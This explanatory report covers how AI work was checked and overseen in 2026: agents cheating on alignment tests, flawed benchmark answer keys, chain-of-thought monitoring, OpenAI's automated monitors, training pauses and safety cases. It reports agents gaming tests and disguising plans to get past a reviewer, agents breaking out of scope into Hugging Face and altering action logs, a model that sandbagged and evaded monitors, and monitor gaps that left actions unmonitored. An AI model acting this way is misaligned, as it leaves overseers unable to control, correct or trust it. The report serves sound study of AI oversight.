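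The monitor caught cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from these 39 cases. The true number of cases could be higher, because Claude both did the research and monitored it, and it may fail to recognise the same tricks in both roles. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

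The problem was checkable because people had already done the difficult conceptual work of deciding what counts as deception or flattery and turning that into tests. The agents only had to find a way to score better. Nobody can write a test for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is mostly about research that has no ready-made tests.

Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to take longer to test as well. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, because quick feedback is easier to get for capabilities. If so, verification would slow safety research even without a human reviewer.

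In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a slightly more capable model by choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version's score on the conversational audit had risen to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is less convincing than the other agents' success on tests they had never seen.

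### When the answer key is wrong

Automatic checks depend on the skill of the people who write them, and even well-known tests have turned out to contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that ask AI systems to fix real faults in software. A program marks each solution by running tests on it. The name includes "Verified" because human developers screened the problems in 2024.

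In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because AI models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A perfect programmer might therefore fail problems that a weaker system passed by remembering the expected answer.

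Mathematics tests have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can mark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, describes a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. A system that correctly solved a problem would have been marked wrong if the stored answer was incorrect.

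People found these errors partly because strong systems kept failing problems they should have been able to solve. A test that accepts bad solutions is harder to notice because it only raises scores. OpenAI's audit focused on problems that models often failed, so it was a poor way to find tests that were too easy to pass. Such tests are the more dangerous kind when people rely on tests to approve software or a safety method, and training an AI system on them would reward bad work.

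Writing and correcting the tests is itself a form of human verification, and a mistake in one test affects every solution that it marks.

### Mostly delegation

When there was more output than people could review, the main response was to have machines do more of the checking. At He and colleagues' company, AI systems reviewed about 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, so at most 16 per cent had no review. Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. They may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or they may have hardly looked at it.

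The company first tried waiting for human review, and delays grew through 2025. They shrank after more of the code could skip substantive human review. This fits the earlier calculation that pressure to give up human review is greatest when review is the main cause of delay. This is one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and a public target to meet, so others may have kept human review for longer.

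Chen and colleagues reasonably delegated from the beginning, since they had several independent tests and could find out within an hour or so whether a method had worked. Kirgis and colleagues had no test that could replace an expert, so they waited days for people to read two papers. A research team can wait that long for an experiment, but an AI company with thousands of such papers would have to leave most of them unused or trust AI reviewers that nobody has shown to be reliable.

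Nearly all the work in these studies was within human competence. Given enough time, an engineer could have read any of the pull requests, and the experts had little trouble recognising the two bad papers. People gave up much of the checking anyway because there was too much of it. A company can measure the hours review adds to each change but not the faults nobody has found, so its figures will tend to make less human review look better.

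## Oversight at AI companies as automation advanced in 2026

An AI company has to check what its systems do as well as what they produce, because an agent with access to tools can cause harm before anyone reviews its work. Chan and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together outside their permitted scope, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI has since published a lot about how it changed its oversight, but outsiders have checked only part of its account.

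### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, an agent that can't make a program pass a test might delete the test. A monitor can easily catch this if the agent first writes that it is going to cheat, but if the agent writes nothing, the monitor sees only a deleted file, which could be ordinary tidying.

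People can read a model's reasoning to check how it did the work, which can help even when they can't judge the work itself. Someone who couldn't follow a proof might still understand a note in which the model planned to skip a step.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains why the company has relied on this method. Training rewards a model only for its results, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. If developers penalised incriminating thoughts, the model might learn to act on them without writing them down. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure.

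Monitoring models' written reasoning has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

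These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Pachocki attributes the decline to several changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hopes researchers can reverse the decline, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with detectors that look inside the model. But each of these changes came from making models more capable or more useful, so monitoring will probably get harder unless that research succeeds.

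OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Taken alone, this could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that it was harder to catch. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught Sol 80 times and Astra 40 times, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour.

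Other evidence suggests that Astra really was better behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes traps that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems while working on a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Testers can see whether a model attacked something without reading its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that monitors shown only a model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol, which would also help oversight. The remaining worry is that a model may behave well because it recognises the trap.

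### Monitoring by other AI systems

People couldn't read all this reasoning even if it were always honest. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, so that is about 7.5 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so it would take more than 60 million people to read that much in a day.

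Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs that used tools without it. It had, in effect, skipped those checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the system it introduced afterwards:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
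2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

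People see only what machines select for them. If they can't decide what to do about it, the work stops, so human judgement can still cause delay, but only for the small part of the work that triggers a serious alert. OpenAI aims to send an alert within half an hour of the first sign of trouble, so an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

In August OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing, and for any use of Astra with tools. When it released Astra, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers who use the model with tools. The monitor can mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, the customer may then have to review the action before the agent continues, although she may know less about the danger than OpenAI's staff.

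OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company that monitored everything at that rate would lose about a sixth of its output, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Still, losing a sixth of output is a modest loss compared with waiting for people to read everything, which explains why a company would delegate the reading.

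METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. They said they had not verified the fixes.

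### When the companies waited

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company also paused employees' access to a model for long tasks after it failed in ways OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. The table lists the larger interruptions that followed. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

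| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | Steps before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra had dangerous cybersecurity skills | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Stronger isolation of research systems, attempts by testers to break them, and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same events | Until 28 August | Smaller trial runs, and new safety and security requirements |
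| Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access during training | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to break out, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown controls |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still on hold on 18 November | OpenAI says it needs more time to meet its safety standards |

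Anthropic paused later than OpenAI. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In August it said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on 31 August, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to safety incidents.

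These pauses are good evidence that doubts about safety can hold up AI development, but weaker evidence that human review of AI outputs does. OpenAI's staff spent the 11 days in September repairing the systems that contain its models and collecting evidence that the repairs worked, not reading a backlog of proofs or programs. In this case, the company was short of safeguards as well as verification.

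AI systems supplied much of that evidence. Teams of agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. Failing to find more flaws couldn't prove that none were left. OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

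The pauses were also fairly short, at two weeks and 11 days, for a total of 25 days or about 7 per cent of a year. Each followed an incident, so OpenAI was responding to failures rather than waiting for proof that a new system was safe. Its August and September accounts of the largest training run include no test score that the model had to reach before the run could restart, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted because it had enough evidence or because it was unwilling to wait longer.

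The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own test results. It also suggests that good behaviour in one model may not carry over to the next. The previous Astra model had stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed in this respect.

Pachocki expects more delays of this kind. He writes that AI progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI likewise argued in an appeal to policymakers that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace. Verification would then be a bottleneck because companies chose to wait for it, and they might choose differently as the disadvantages of delay grew. Pachocki himself gives a reason to keep going,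 which is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against other people's dangerous systems.

### Safety cases before training continues

A pause after an accident happens only if someone decides to stop, but when a safety case is required, work can't continue until someone has made the argument for continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in industries where failures can kill people.

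A safety case connects a claim to evidence. For a training run, the claim might be that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. The argument could be that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and that staff would stop it in time. The evidence would include the results of attempted break-outs, the share of planted attacks that the monitors caught, and timed shutdown drills. A reviewer can challenge any part of this. She might, for example, accept the drills but object that the planted attacks were easier to spot than real ones.

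*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI adopted a similar position on training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star".

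Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, people and AI agents would check the training data. Developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and training could not go ahead if this recognition exceeded set limits. Developers would also hide the model's reasoning from the automated graders and keep unalterable records of its actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers' performance reviews would cover the safety case and the response to any incident.

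Giving each reviewer a veto lets one doubtful manager stop a run. But the managers all work for a company that loses money when a run stops, and they could all be mistakenly confident. If AI agents wrote a safety case thousands of pages long, the managers could also approve work they didn't understand.

OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. An engineer who certifies a slightly longer wing can rely on much of what she knew about the shorter one, but a model that gains a new skill halfway through training may invalidate a safety case written at the start. Developers would therefore have to keep revising the safety case during training.

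By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that its requirements slowed releases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI had also cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. Staff have half an hour to assess a serious alert, so the time they take to decide now matters more than the time it takes to stop the model.

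### Fewer chances to notice a fault

If agents take over the repair of failed training runs, people could lose both the opportunities and the expertise that Chan and colleagues worry about. A researcher who repairs a run herself might look through the model's answers and discover that it had been earning rewards by a trick. If an agent repairs the run, she may see only a short report that the fault is gone, and so lose the opportunity to notice the trick. After several years of reading such reports, she may also be less able to recognise this kind of trick, and colleagues hired in the meantime may never have learned to.

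The loss would be most serious if a misaligned system were helping to build its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" their development, for instance by corrupting their training data. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers record everything they have used a model for, including data it generated and answers it graded, so that they can undo the effects if it turns out to be misaligned. These records would make the damage easier to repair, but only after someone had discovered the misalignment.

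Chan and colleagues present the loss of expertise as a risk but don't measure it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of AI-written papers, experts were able to find the flaws because they had spent months on the same questions, which is a good reason to take the risk seriously. An AI company could measure the loss by planting faults in its own research systems every year and recording how many its staff found, with and without AI help.

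The main counter-argument is that AI can also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues accept this, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Pachocki adds that progress in alignment and monitoring has usually come from progress in AI generally. For example, training from human feedback was essential to the early AI assistants, and developers could not read a model's chain of thought until they had built models that reasoned in writing. If he is right, a long halt to AI research would also delay the methods people need to check AI.

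Both arguments could be correct. AI agents might find ten times as many security flaws while the staff who supervise them understand the systems less well each year. That loss of understanding would matter most where people have to judge whether a model will keep its values in unfamiliar situations. To judge that, they would need a theory of how models generalise. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory one, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

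### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in August and September 2025, almost a year before the Hugging Face attack. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and non-profits. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

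Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Several people expected human involvement to shrink because it slowed the work. One professor predicted that once AI could carry out whole research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people. A scientist at a leading company called human time a key constraint on progress and expected that constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers well enough. OpenAI's use of AI monitors fits the scientist's prediction that checking would be delegated to AI. The professor's forecast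 fits less well with the pauses of 2026, when OpenAI held back its models despite the cost.

Only two participants said the hard part of having research ideas was validation, meaning telling good ideas from bad ones. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews. The researchers therefore didn't widely regard checking as the main obstacle, though the interviews took place before anyone had seen a major company stop training over safety doubts.

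They also expected outsiders to see less of the most capable systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected public release. The paper's summary gives a higher figure for the first group, 17 of all 25, so the exact share is uncertain.

The sample was small and not random, and about six in seven people invited did not take part. One researcher developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions on some questions. The results are useful for understanding participants' reasons, but they can't establish what most AI researchers believe.

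### Outside evaluators, reporting and limits on pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements with nuclear and banking supervision in the United States.

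Embedded evaluators would make it harder to skip checks unnoticed, because they could see whether staff investigate alerts or dismiss them, and whether a safety case omits an inconvenient test. They would also have less reason than the company's managers to approve a run just because it was late. They would do little to ease a throughput limit, because a few evaluators can't read work that thousands of employees have no time for. They also wouldn't remove a competence limit if they understood the systems no better than the staff. The review by METR and Redwood shows that outsiders can find faults a company has missed, but they also need enough access and time to check the repairs.

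Mandatory reporting could show where human review delays work and where it has quietly stopped. Chan and colleagues found that current rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest that companies report how much of the research AI does, how people oversee it, how they decide to expand a system's internal use, and any incidents. Anthropic already publishes an estimate of how much research Claude leads, but voluntary figures are hard to compare.

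Many of the researchers in the interview study preferred this approach to "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response. One said that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it follows the danger that people care about. Others doubted that anyone could enforce such limits or choose the right time to introduce them.

Limiting how often companies produce new systems would directly relieve a throughput limit. Suppose reviewers need three months to assess each new system, and a company produces one every two months. After a year it has six systems and four completed assessments. If the law allowed only one new system every three months, the reviewers could keep up. The extra time would help with a competence limit only if researchers used it to find better ways of checking. A pace limit that applied to every company would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting.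 Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools for limiting pace, but warn that a government could misuse them to slow every company except one it favoured.

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed rules for AI development. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, a few hours after Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of development. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. Under their proposal, society could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

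OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8. The measure is precise, but Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
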